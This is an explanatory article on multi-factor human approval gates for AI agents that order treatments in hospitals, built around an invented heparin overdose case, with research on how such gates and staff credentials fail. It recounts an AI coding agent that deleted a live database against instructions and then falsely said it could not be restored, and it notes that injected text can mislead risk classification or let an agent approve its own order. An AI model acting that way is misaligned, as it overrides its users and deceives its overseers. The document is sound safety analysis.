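# Multi-factor human authorisation for critical AI actions in clinical settings, and where it fails as a safety control

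## When clinical AI systems act, and who must approve

Multi-factor human authorisation is a safety measure for hospitals that use AI. Software holds an action proposed by an AI system until one or more people have approved it, each proving their identity with, for example, a password, badge or fingerprint. The measure is meant for critical actions, which could seriously harm a patient if wrong and which staff could not undo in time, such as giving a large dose of a blood thinner. The technical block that holds the action is called an authorisation gate, or gate, and the people who must approve the action are called approvers.

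Hospitals had little use for an authorisation gate while their AI systems only gave advice. A program might warn that two drugs interact badly, but a doctor still had to read the warning, decide what to do and write the order. Some newer systems can fill in the order themselves and, if they have the permissions, send it. From here on, "clinical AI agent" means a system that can prepare or carry out such actions. There is little direct evidence on how well gates work for these agents, and much of the relevant evidence comes from older research on medication safety and on how people work with machines.

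### From advice to action

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposed five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. Suppose a blood test shows low potassium (this example is not from the article). At level A0, informational support, the system displays the result next to earlier ones. At A1, advisory decision support, it recommends a dose of potassium, and a doctor who agrees writes the order. At A2, human-confirmed execution, the system prepares the complete order but sends it only after a person approves it. At A3, bounded delegated action, the system sends the order without anyone approving that particular case, provided the case falls within limits the hospital set beforehand. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it might manage the patient's potassium over days, adjusting the treatment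 as results come in.

Liu and Liu name two of the steps between levels. At the action-enablement boundary, between A1 and A2, the system starts to prepare something executable, and a person must give explicit, informed approval of each case before release. At the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, that approval is no longer required.

The gate therefore applies only at A2. At A1 there is no prepared order to hold, and at A3 nobody has to approve the order before it goes. The definition of A2 allows one approver or two, so a two-person gate is a stricter form of A2. The hardest part of the definition to meet is that approval must be "informed". Software can record that a doctor pressed the button, but it cannot directly record whether the doctor understood what they were approving, and an uninformed approval also opens the gate.

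A level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, not to a whole product. The same agent could be at A3 for booking a follow-up appointment and at A2 for ordering an anticoagulant. Liu and Liu apply their scale to documented systems and invented scenarios to show how the classification works, and they note that this does not establish that any system is reliable or that delegation is safe. They also do not treat A4 as the goal, since a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2.

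Other scales number their levels differently. Level 2 in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* covers systems that make recommendations for a clinician to approve or reject but change nothing themselves, so it is closer to Liu and Liu's A1 than to their A2. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks into four tiers and reserves tier 0 for the high-stakes judgments that a physician may not delegate at all. It also lists reasons to review a task more strictly, including uncertainty and severe or irreversible harm, and calls for rules on who may act on the AI's output, who must attest to it and when a second review is necessary.

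There is broad agreement on where human approval belongs. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order for approval and placing it autonomously as different levels of agency, and says human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible action and least meaningful as a nominal final review. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes that hospitals set thresholds for which actions an agent may carry out automatically, which a clinician must confirm and which need escalation. These design proposals explain why someone would want an approval step, but leave open whether the person approving an order will notice that it is wrong.

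### How far hospitals have gone

Health system executives told Becker's Hospital Review that most of the AI agents they now run do administrative work. At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, an agent triaged more than 150,000 IT support tickets in five months, and call-centre AI agents cancel and reschedule appointments. Clinical use is much less common. Mass General Brigham's chief information and digital officer said it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond the departments that tried them.

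Product names are a poor guide to whether a clinical AI system acts on its own. Oracle Health sells a Clinical AI Agent, but the version for nurses, as described in TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*, finds information in the record, summarises it and helps with charting, none of which involves placing an order. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025. They found that systems vendors promoted as autonomous were working under near-total human oversight, for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. Twenty interviews, some of them arranged through other interviewees, cannot show how common such oversight is, but *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* also describes current deployments as substantially human-supervised.

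Clinical AI systems are becoming able to do more, however. In September 2026 OpenAI linked its ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's electronic health record, but the link could only read patient records, not write to them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. Two months later OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) presented agents that click, type and move between the programs that clinical staff already use, for work such as insurance requests, referrals and discharge planning. Customers can configure which approvals the agents need and keep audit logs. Each hospital's settings may therefore determine whether a given action needs approval.

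AI systems have gone furthest towards acting on their own in prescribing, and they have done so in Utah. State and federal law do not ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Around the turn of the year, the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. Under the plan described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system would then handle that class alone.

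The state's figures for the first five months come from the stage when a physician still reviewed every recommendation. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged from information the AI had gathered, so the 91% agreement rate cannot show how many wrong renewals they would have caught.

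Utah added three more pilots in October 2026. One of them, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI program prescribe eight topical acne medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physician review changes as the pilot grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out, which is A2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. Beyond that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. The pilot crosses the delegation boundary at patient 101, when prescriptions start going out without prior human approval, although the software need not change and every prescription will still carry a clinician's name.

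A second pilot, from August AI, takes a similar approach to refilling long-term medicines for stable adults. Licensed prescribers at first review refills before they reach the patient, then in later phases review them only afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The company needs written approval from regulators before it may reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. The pilots cover low-risk or routine medicines, and the published accounts describe review by a single clinician. They are the closest thing to a working approval requirement for AI prescribing, but they still fall short of requiring two people to approve a dangerous drug on a hospital ward.

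Professional bodies have started to write guidance on clinical AI agents. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it asks health care providers to define what an agent may do and what human or institutional oversight it needs, and to revisit both as evidence comes in.

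### Authentication, authorisation, verification and oversight

A badge tap can look like any of four different things, and people who confuse them quickly go wrong when they argue about approval gates.

Authentication is establishing who a person is. A nurse holds her badge to a reader, types a PIN, and the medicine cabinet opens under her name. The badge and the PIN are credentials, which the system accepts as proof of identity. They are also different factors, or kinds of proof. A factor can be something the person knows, something the person holds or a feature of the person's body. Strictly speaking, "multi-factor" describes only authentication. One doctor with a badge and a PIN has passed multi-factor authentication, but two doctors who each enter only a password have not. In the phrase "multi-factor human authorisation", the term also covers the additional person. A second factor makes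 it harder for someone else to pose as the doctor, whereas a second person is there in case the doctor is wrong.

Authorisation is permission for a particular action from someone entitled to give it. For example, a consultant signs the order for a course of chemotherapy. A medical student on the same ward may have a badge that correctly identifies them to the hospital's system, but their signature does not permit the treatment.

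Verification means checking that the action is right for this patient. For example, a pharmacist looks up the latest kidney tests and recalculates an antibiotic dose before releasing it.

Oversight is broader and slower than any of these. It is the ability to watch how a system behaves across many cases and to correct it, restrict it or switch it off. A hospital's medicines committee might notice that an agent's insulin orders run high at weekends and stop it from ordering insulin until someone has found out why.

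A gate can enforce authentication and authorisation by blocking an order until people in the right roles provide the right credentials. Verification happens only if the approvers do it. An approver acting in good faith can prove their identity and give valid permission within a few seconds without checking the dose.

### The older practices behind the gate

Hospitals were asking for signatures before they used AI. A licensed prescriber has long had to sign each prescription, taking responsibility for the treatment. For medicines the hospital considers especially dangerous, a second nurse often checks the drug, dose and patient before the first nurse gives the medicine. A witness also commonly watches and signs when staff take out or discard controlled drugs (opioids and other medicines that the law restricts because people misuse them).

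The three practices that the gate borrows from serve different purposes, but it is easy to assume that the gate serves them all. The prescriber's signature gives permission, the second nurse looks for mistakes, and the witness at the controlled-drugs cupboard is there largely to deter theft. Someone who watches a colleague pour away leftover morphine can confirm the quantity but has no reason to ask whether the original dose suited the patient. Designers who copy the witness's signature into a gate may get a signature without the check for mistakes they expected.

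Another difference is that in the older practices a person normally originates the order, and a colleague can ask what they had in mind. An AI agent's proposal arrives complete and neatly laid out, but it does not come from a colleague who has examined the patient. Findings from medication safety are still the best evidence available on many points, but they need to be applied to AI agents with some care.

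### An invented case: the heparin order

Consider a hospital, a patient and an agent that are all made up. The patient has a clot in the lung and needs heparin, a drug that slows clotting. Treatment starts with a bolus, a single large dose into a vein, which this hospital sets at 80 units for each kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 70 kg, so the right dose is

80 units/kg × 70 kg = 5,600 units.

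When the patient arrived, however, the scale was showing pounds. It read 154, and a member of staff typed 154 into a field that the record treats as kilograms. The agent takes the weight from the record, applies the hospital's rule and prepares an order for

80 units/kg × 154 kg = 12,320 units.

That is 2.2 times the intended dose, or 176 units per kilogram of the patient's actual weight. Too much heparin can cause serious bleeding, including in the brain. Doctors can neutralise it with another drug, but that does not repair the damage from a bleed that has already begun, so the bolus counts as a critical action. In this example, nobody has set a maximum dose in the ordering software, which might have stopped the order before anyone saw it.

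The hospital runs the agent at A2, with a gate that holds the heparin order until a prescriber and a nurse have each approved it with their own credentials. Both approvers are who they claim to be and are authorised to approve heparin.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, so an approver who multiplies 80 by the weight on the screen will get 12,320 and may feel reassured. To find the error, the prescriber or the nurse has to doubt the 154 and check it against an older weight in the notes, the scale, or the patient in the bed, who does not look 154 kg.

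## How an authorisation gate works, step by step

The agent has now prepared the heparin order for 12,320 units and will send it unless the gate blocks it. The gate has to be code that runs outside the agent, because telling the agent to wait is not enough. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on controlling AI agents, describes a case from July 2025 in which a customer of Replit, a programming service, repeatedly told Replit's AI agent to leave the code alone. The agent then erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It could do this because its credentials still worked there. A hospital has the same problem if its agent can send heparin orders by any route that avoids the gate.

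### The heparin order at the gate

The software first checks whether the order needs approval, using rules the hospital has written to sort the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Reading information is at the bottom of UT Austin's scale and needs no approval. Further up are actions with consequences outside the system, such as sending an email, and a person must approve the exact content of each one. Irreversible actions, which would include the heparin bolus, are at the top and need either approval from two people or an emergency override.

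*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, for companies that build agents, also recommends fixed rules for sorting actions by risk. A language model that reads the same documents as the agent should not make the final decision, because someone could plant text in those documents that leads the model to mark a dangerous action as low-risk. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because an order that the rules class as routine never reaches an approver.

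Suppose the agent finishes the order at 14:00. The software freezes it and stores the patient, drug, dose, route and timing, along with the facts the order relies on, such as the patient's weight of 154 kg and that no heparin is already running. It then calculates a digest of this record, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes the dose from 12,320 to 12,330 units, the digest changes too. The approvers approve this exact order, including its dose, and not just the decision to treat the clot.

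Both approvers then see the order on a screen. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if the screen shows only the proposed action. Reviewers also need the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences. For the heparin order, the most useful items would be the patient's weight, who entered it and when, and any earlier weights in the notes. A screen that shows only "Heparin 12,320 units IV, approve?" omits the weight, which is the number that is wrong. The agent's reasoning would help less, since its arithmetic is correct.

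At 14:04 the prescriber approves with a badge and a PIN. The software checks that the credentials are valid and that this person may prescribe heparin. It then stores an approval containing the order's digest, the prescriber's identity, the time, an expiry time and a single-use random number. UT Austin's example allows 15 minutes, so the nurse has until 14:19 to approve under her own name. The software must reject a second approval from the prescriber's account. Without the single-use number, a faulty program could send the same pair of approvals again and release a second bolus.

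The nurse approves at 14:10. Immediately before sending the order, the software compares the digests, confirms that both approvals are unused and unexpired, and checks that the facts it stored at 14:00 are still true. If every check passes, it sends the order. The gate makes no further checks after that, but someone on the ward still has to prepare and give the drug, and might notice the error at the bedside.

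Finally, the software records what it released, who approved it and what happened next. Staff should be able to check that record against something other than the agent's account. In the Replit case, the agent also wrongly reported that nobody could restore the database. For the heparin order, the hospital could compare the approved dose with the dose the nurse charted.

### When the order does not go through

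If the nurse refuses at 14:10, the software cancels the order, even though the prescriber has already approved it. UT Austin's slides recommend that a blocked action come back with the reason, the current state and a proposed next step that the agent has prepared but not carried out. If the nurse writes "check the weight" and somebody corrects it, the agent can prepare a new order for 5,600 units. The new order has a new digest, and both people have to approve it. The next approver should also be able to see the earlier refusal, because an agent that keeps proposing the same treatment may eventually reach someone less careful.

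A change after approval is harder to handle. Suppose a colleague corrects the weight to 70 kg at 14:07, between the two approvals. The frozen order is still for 12,320 units, but the software stored the weight with it, so the final check fails, the prescriber's approval lapses and the agent has to start again. If the software had stored only the patient, drug and dose, the digest would still match, and the nurse's approval at 14:10 would release the wrong dose. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which facts an order depends on, because the software rechecks only the facts they list.

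If nobody answers a request, both the slides and the AWS guidance treat the silence as a reason to stop. AWS also suggests passing the request to a second set of reviewers. An Amazon sample program described in Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* waits 24 hours for a decision and then rejects the request. That wait might be acceptable for an expense claim, but a patient with a clot in the lung could die in that time. Stopping is an unsafe default when doing nothing causes harm, as it often does in a hospital, so a clinical gate also needs an emergency override.

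### Two factors and two people

The American rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs require two authentication factors at one step and two people at another. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the country's drug laws, issued them in 2010, and they are now part of the federal regulations (21 CFR 1311). The DEA wrote them for human prescribers, long before clinical AI agents existed, but they include many of the same steps as the heparin gate.

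To sign a prescription, a prescriber must give two different factors, such as a password and a fingerprint. eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), the government's online text of the rules, sets out the steps. The program displays the patient's name and the drug, strength, quantity and directions. The prescriber marks the prescription as ready, then gives both factors while these details are still on the screen. If anyone alters the details between marking and signing, the prescriber must review the prescription again. An alteration after the signature cancels it. One signature may cover several prescriptions for the same patient, but DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* rules out signing for several patients at once.

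The second factor mainly protects against misuse by other people in the building. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) points out that staff share computers and work close together, so they have many chances to watch a prescriber type a password. Someone who learns the password still can't sign without the second factor. The DEA rejected some software companies' suggestion that a clear log would do instead, because if someone else signed with a doctor's credential, the log would wrongly show the doctor as the signer. It also rejected using a fingerprint alone, because readers sometimes match the wrong person. The rules allow a false match rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

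The rules require at least two people to take part when a practice or hospital decides who may sign. In a private practice, one person enters the new prescriber's permission and a second, who must be a registered prescriber, confirms it with two factors. In hospitals that check identities themselves, two people approve the list of prescribers, then one person in a separate department enters the permissions and another activates them, so at least four people take part. This protects against an insider adding a friend to the list. It also protects against an impostor who has obtained a credential with false papers, because the credential does not work for signing until two people have granted access.

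Under these rules, no second person has to approve an individual prescription. A doctor who mistakenly prescribes ten times the right dose of morphine can sign the prescription with two valid factors, and the screen that the prescriber must review need not show the patient's weight. Any check on the dose has to come from elsewhere, such as the pharmacist. The DEA acknowledges that checking identities will not stop a registered prescriber from issuing invalid prescriptions or letting staff issue them in his name.

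Requiring two factors from the prescriber does not involve a second person who might notice the 154 in the heparin order. If the gate requires only a password from each of two approvers, a nurse who knows the prescriber's password could enter both passwords. To address both problems, a hospital has to require two factors from each of two people.

### A published design for healthcare agents

AWS's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences* is a technical post with sample code for a hospital agent that sorts requests into three tiers. The agent can look up a patient's name without approval. A person must authorise the request before the agent retrieves vital signs or medical conditions. To discharge a patient, the agent needs approval from an outside supervisor, who is notified by email.

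The middle tier protects privacy more than it prevents wrong treatment, because the agent is only reading. Discharge is the only action in the example that changes a patient's care. Someone other than the person using the agent must approve it, which is a real safeguard, but only one approval is needed.

The post describes several ways to program the approvals that differ in how much a single approval covers. One version lets the user answer "yes", "no" or "trust". After "trust", the agent may use the same function for any patient for the rest of the session without asking again. Another version limits "trust" to one patient and one kind of request, and rejects anyone who is not a physician. A third asks for approval every time.

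The discharge code is the most worrying because it doesn't store which patient an approval was for. After the supervisor approves a discharge, the program stores the word "approved" for the session, so the code as printed would let the agent discharge the next patient as "pre-approved". A heparin gate built this way could hold the first bolus until the right people had approved it, then release every later one without approval, at any dose.

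This is teaching code for developers to adapt, and nothing in the post suggests that a hospital runs it unchanged. It is also looser than Amazon's own security guidance. There, AWS says that any standing permission should cover a narrowly defined operation, and that riskier operations should either be ineligible for standing permission or need fresh confirmation at intervals. Developers who copy the sample without reading the guidance might miss the difference, because the approval prompt would look right the first time they test it.

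### Whether the software carries out the decision

Even when a person makes the right decision, the software may not follow it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in an audit from November 2026. They measured separately whether rejected actions stayed undone and whether approved actions were carried out, because a system that never acts would pass the first test and fail the second. They also checked what had changed in the underlying records instead of relying on the agent's report that it had finished.

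The first experiment used 100 cases, set in a simulated online shop, in which an agent had proposed an action such as cancelling an order. Each case was run with three AI models, once with an approval and once with a rejection from the same starting point. None of the 300 rejected actions went ahead. Of the 300 approved actions, 293 were complete at the end. In most of the other seven, the agent had asked for confirmation again, once because the price had changed, which a customer might well want to know. Zero failures in 100 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each model, so the experiment cannot show that rejected actions never go ahead.

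The software around the models did worse. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a ready-made program that pauses the agent, waits for approval and starts it again. In tests of one framework, CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after a pause, because the program saved the approval but lost track of the work waiting for it. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. In Google's framework, when the user approved two cancellations in one reply, only one took place. On a ward, a fault like this would leave staff believing heparin had been ordered when it had not.

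Another framework, Agno, failed at the final recheck. The user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up the reserve. The transfer still went ahead in all four test cases. When the user withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, the withdrawn transfer ran before the software processed the new instruction. The hospital equivalent is an order that goes out at the old dose after somebody has corrected the patient's weight.

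Deng and colleagues also examined approval steps in publicly shared workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office work. Pressing "Reject" stopped the action in 55 of the 59 workflows they could fairly compare. Of the other four, one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the item as approved. An inspection that checked only whether an approval step existed would have passed all four.

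These figures do not measure how often deployed systems fail, because the researchers picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret and designed many of the other cases to provoke trouble. None of the systems was clinical. But the faults are ordinary programming mistakes, and a hospital has no reason to assume its own gate is free of them. It can check this fairly easily by rejecting a test order and then looking in the pharmacy system to see whether anything arrived.

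### What the gate needs from its approvers

A correctly built gate reliably blocks any action that the required people have not approved and records whose credentials approved each action that went ahead. For example, an AI agent that proposes heparin cannot send the order alone, and if the patient bleeds, investigators can see what was on the screen and which two accounts approved the order.

However, no step in the sequence checks whether the patient weighs 154 kg. If that weight is wrong, the gate could work perfectly and still release 12,320 units at 14:10. It can catch wrong actions as well as unapproved ones only if six conditions hold.

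1. Only its owner uses each credential. Otherwise two approvals in the log may be the work of one person.
2. The approvers judge independently. The nurse has to form her own view of the dose, without leaning on the fact that the prescriber has already approved it.
3. They attend to the order in front of them, including when it is the thirtieth of the shift and the other twenty-nine were fine.
4. They can recognise a wrong proposal. For the heparin order, that means having some reason to doubt the weight and some way to check it.
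5. The approval still fits the patient when the action runs. A correct dose approved at 14:10 becomes a dangerous one if the patient starts bleeding at 14:12.
6. They can refuse, or act in an emergency, without causing worse harm. A nurse who expects a refusal to leave the clot untreated for hours may approve a dose she has doubts about.

The gate can work even when the conditions hold for only one approver. A nurse who doubts the 154 and feels able to refuse can stop the order, even if the prescriber approved it carelessly. The second approver gives the hospital another chance to stop the order. It loses that chance entirely if one person enters both credentials, and loses much of it if the nurse approves because the prescriber did.

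Software can support some of the conditions. It can require a fingerprint, hide the first approver's decision until the second has decided, or recheck the latest blood results before releasing the drug. It can also show the patient's earlier weights next to the new one, but somebody still has to look at them.

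## Does each credential stand for one person?

The gate's software cannot identify who is at the keyboard. If the heparin gate requires only passwords, a prescriber who is busy with another patient might give the nurse his password so that she does not have to wait, and she could then enter both approvals herself.

Research on hospital staff suggests that this is a realistic worry. But it covers ordinary access to patient records, not approval gates for AI agents, so it cannot be used to estimate how often staff would share credentials at a gate. Staff may guard the power to approve heparin more carefully than the power to open a chart, but they may also feel more pressure to share it because a patient is waiting.

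### How common sharing is

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017) ran a four-question online survey in Israel from January 2014 to January 2015, reported in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. They sent it to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff, and they estimate that about 2,500 people saw it. Of the 299 who answered, 220 (73.6%) said that a colleague had at some point given them log-in details. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) said so, compared with 38 of 66 nurses. The 171 people who gave a number reported receiving an average of 4.75 sets of credentials each, with a maximum of 25.

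The 73.6% is easy to over-interpret because it counts respondents who had ever received a colleague's credentials, whether or not they used them. A senior doctor may have been remembering something that happened as an intern. The researchers asked about receiving credentials because they thought people would be reluctant to admit sharing their own. People who answer a survey about passwords may also differ from those who ignore it. If none of the 2,200 or so people who saw the survey but didn't answer had ever received a colleague's credentials, the share among everyone who saw it would be only about 9%. That assumption is extreme, but even 9% would be a problem for a gate that relies on nobody sharing.

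Fewer people admitted sharing log-in details in face-to-face interviews. For *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021), Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues held 17 interviews and observed six people at work in the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital. Five members of the support staff said that colleagues shared log-in details. Most interviewees denied doing it, and the researchers never saw it happen. Sharing broke hospital policy, and the researchers suspect that the physicians did not want to admit it. That seems likely, though the support staff did not say how often colleagues shared their details.

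*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security and IT specialists. Koppel and colleagues concluded that getting round the access rules was normal and that staff often taught it to newcomers as correct practice. They based this on how regularly they came across it and did not count how many people did it.

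Staff can also share an account without telling anyone a password, by walking away from a computer. For *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer* (2021), Mohammed, Chandran and colleagues checked the ward computers in one wing of an English hospital and found 36 unattended, of which 18 were unlocked. If a computer was unlocked, the assessor waited three minutes to see whether anyone came back. After reminders by email, posters and on-screen messages, a second check five months later found 15 of 62 unattended computers unlocked. The improvement is encouraging but may not have lasted, since the researchers checked only once after the reminders. An unlocked computer doesn't prove that anyone misused it, but the next person to sit down could act under someone else's name, perhaps without noticing.

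### Why staff share

Hassidim and colleagues asked people why they had needed someone else's credentials. Two of the reasons concerned how hospitals set up accounts. Some people had no account, and others had one that did not let them do their job. The table shows the share of each group that gave each reason, with the share among all other respondents in brackets.

| Group | No account | Too few access rights |
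|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% (28%) | 56% (25%) |
| Interns | 83% (33%) | 69% (24%) |
| Nurses | 10% (61%) | 15% (45%) |

Medical students in Israel may change departments as often as every week, and registering for an account is slow, so a student can start work before having one. During understaffed on-call hours, interns and students take on tasks that their accounts do not cover. Nurses' duties are more precisely defined, so it is easier to give them the right access, and they can pass tasks outside those duties to a doctor. Hassidim and colleagues suggest these explanations but did not test them. But Koppel and colleagues describe a similar problem among residents who change services every 30 days. Someone has to reset their access each time, and when a colleague consults a resident about a former patient, the resident may no longer be able to open that patient's record.

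Slow log-ins are another reason. One physician told Koppel and colleagues about a dictation system that locked after five minutes and took a minute to log back in to. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. An Australian doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives on the usability of the hospital electronic medical record* needed 15 minutes to log in to all the necessary systems. These are individual complaints and probably worse than average, but they help to explain why some clinicians left a session open for the next colleague as a courtesy. Koppel and colleagues cite that habit from earlier research. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* reports that all staff in two small Swedish hospitals that Hedström and colleagues studied used a patient registration system that stayed logged on.

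A shortage of computers has the same effect. Mohammed and colleagues interviewed 13 junior doctors, some of whom left computers unlocked because they were afraid of not finding another one. Others expected to be back in a minute, worried about losing unsaved work or had something more pressing to do. Three did not know this was against the rules, which is a gap that training can fix.

Urgency is another reason a doctor might share a password. A physician in the Dutch study imagined a nurse phoning to ask whether a patient may have a certain medicine, and the doctor answering "Just fix it, I'm busy". A doctor who gives that answer along with a password lets the nurse make the decision as well as enter it. The same could easily happen at a gate if the prescriber has to find a computer before a patient can have heparin.

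In most of these cases, the person sharing a credential is trying to get patients treated. If a hospital forbids sharing but leaves an intern without a working account, the intern must either break the rule or leave the work undone.

### Two names in the log, one decision

When the nurse enters both approvals, the hospital loses the second check, and its record falsely shows that the prescriber approved the order. If the patient bleeds, investigators will question the prescriber, who never saw it. If nothing goes wrong, a manager who counts approvals will conclude that two people are checking every bolus.

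A second person may still check an order when credentials are shared. For example, a medical student might use a consultant's credentials because the student's own account cannot approve heparin. The student could look carefully at the order and even notice the wrong weight, but nobody entitled to give the second permission would have given it.

Approval by phone creates a different problem. Two nurses and a physician told Boonstra and colleagues about doctors who gave spoken consent for a medicine and entered the order later. If a prescriber agrees to heparin over the phone and the nurse enters his approval for him, two people have taken part and both may be entitled to, but the prescriber has agreed to treat the clot without seeing the dose or the patient's weight. A hospital that wants to allow this could at least record it accurately, as the nurse's entry of a spoken approval.

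Shared credentials can also help someone who means harm. Koppel and colleagues mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. An AI agent could misuse a clinician's credentials too. If an agent that clicks and types like a user runs inside a clinician's logged-in session, and the gate accepts a click from that session as approval, the agent could approve its own order. The agent therefore needs its own account, which the gate must never accept as an approver.

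A hospital can use its own log, though not surveys, to get some idea of how often one person enters both approvals. It could look for pairs of approvals made seconds apart on the same computer, or approvals from people who were not on shift. Neither proves credential sharing, since two people on a crowded ward may well use the same machine one after the other, but both would help the hospital decide which approvals to ask staff about.

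### What would stop it

Giving people working accounts before they start would deal with the reasons that most students and interns gave. But this takes administrative work at every rotation, and it cannot fill every gap because some access rights are withheld on purpose. A student should not gain the right to approve heparin just because the consultant is busy. Hassidim and colleagues suggest an option that gives a user full rights for one action and notifies a senior doctor or the security officer. An intern could then act in an emergency under their own name. At a two-person gate, the log should mark this as an exception. If it counted as an ordinary prescriber's approval, people whom the hospital had not judged fit to approve actions could do so unnoticed.

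Fast badge log-in helps with slow systems and open sessions. A user taps a card to get in and taps again to leave, so locking the computer takes almost no effort. The readers are cheap. *Mobile COWs (Computer on Wheels)* reports that an American emergency department paid $82 for each one, though that covers only the hardware. Staff who tried designs for *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* found swiping a card and entering a PIN quick and simple, but some thought inserting the card would be less convenient. Several of the English junior doctors wanted tap-on badges, although one complained that the system sometimes failed and left him looking for a computer without it. People can still lend a badge or leave it behind. Mohammed and colleagues found smartcards still in 20% of the unattended computers. A PIN protects a forgotten card as long as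 nobody else knows the PIN.

A hardware token, a small device that proves its holder's identity, is harder to share than a password. Anyone who learns a password can use it until the owner changes it, whereas only one person can hold a token at a time, and a borrower can't use it after giving it back. But Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff may leave tokens for each other just as they pass on passwords. American rules on controlled drugs forbid prescribers to share the token they sign with, but people do lend things they are not supposed to lend. Using a phone as the token saves buying a device, but emergency rooms and other critical areas often restrict mobile phones, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *MFA for Hospitals* (2023), written by the security company Thales. Medical staff interviewed for *Enhancing Privacy Controls for Patients via a Selective Authentic Electronic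 Health Record Exchange Service* worried that two-factor log-in would take extra time and clicks, especially when sessions timed out.

Fingerprints give the best protection against approval in an absent colleague's name, because the prescriber must be present to give one, but readers do not work for everyone. Koppel and colleagues describe a large city hospital where death certificates required a doctor's digital thumbprint, but the machine could read only one doctor's thumbs. That doctor signed all the certificates, whoever had treated the patient. Each thumbprint belonged to the named doctor, but the signature no longer showed who knew how the patient had died. An unreliable reader on a heparin gate could likewise lead to one prescriber approving orders for everyone's patients. Hassidim and colleagues also warn that fingerprint checks may drive staff back to paper forms, which can get lost.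 They did not measure this effect, but a hospital should have a fallback ready before any reader fails.

None of this helps much if the gate requires credentials only at log-in. If it requires them again at approval, an open session is no longer enough to release a drug. This adds a few seconds if the system works well, and perhaps a minute if it resembles the dictation system. For heparin, it is probably most sensible to use a badge tap to open the record and a fingerprint at approval, with a PIN and token for people whose fingerprints the reader cannot read. This limits the slower step to the few actions that need it. The arrangement will still fail wherever people lack the accounts they need to do their work, so a hospital should provide those accounts first.

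### What American law may require

American hospitals may eventually have less choice about using multi-factor authentication. The HIPAA Security Rule, which sets out how health care organisations must protect electronic patient information, currently treats it as "addressable". This means that an organisation may use an equivalent alternative where multi-factor authentication would not be reasonable and appropriate, according to Bradley's *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025). In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed making it compulsory for all technology assets, with limited exceptions. These include certain older systems and, according to a summary in the National Law Review, emergencies in which multi-factor authentication is infeasible, provided that other safeguards are in place.

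HHS's proposed *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would also require organisations to verify the identity of any person or technology asset, including software, that seeks access to their systems. As far as the text shows, HHS did not write this requirement with clinical AI agents in mind, but it would fit well with giving each agent its own account.

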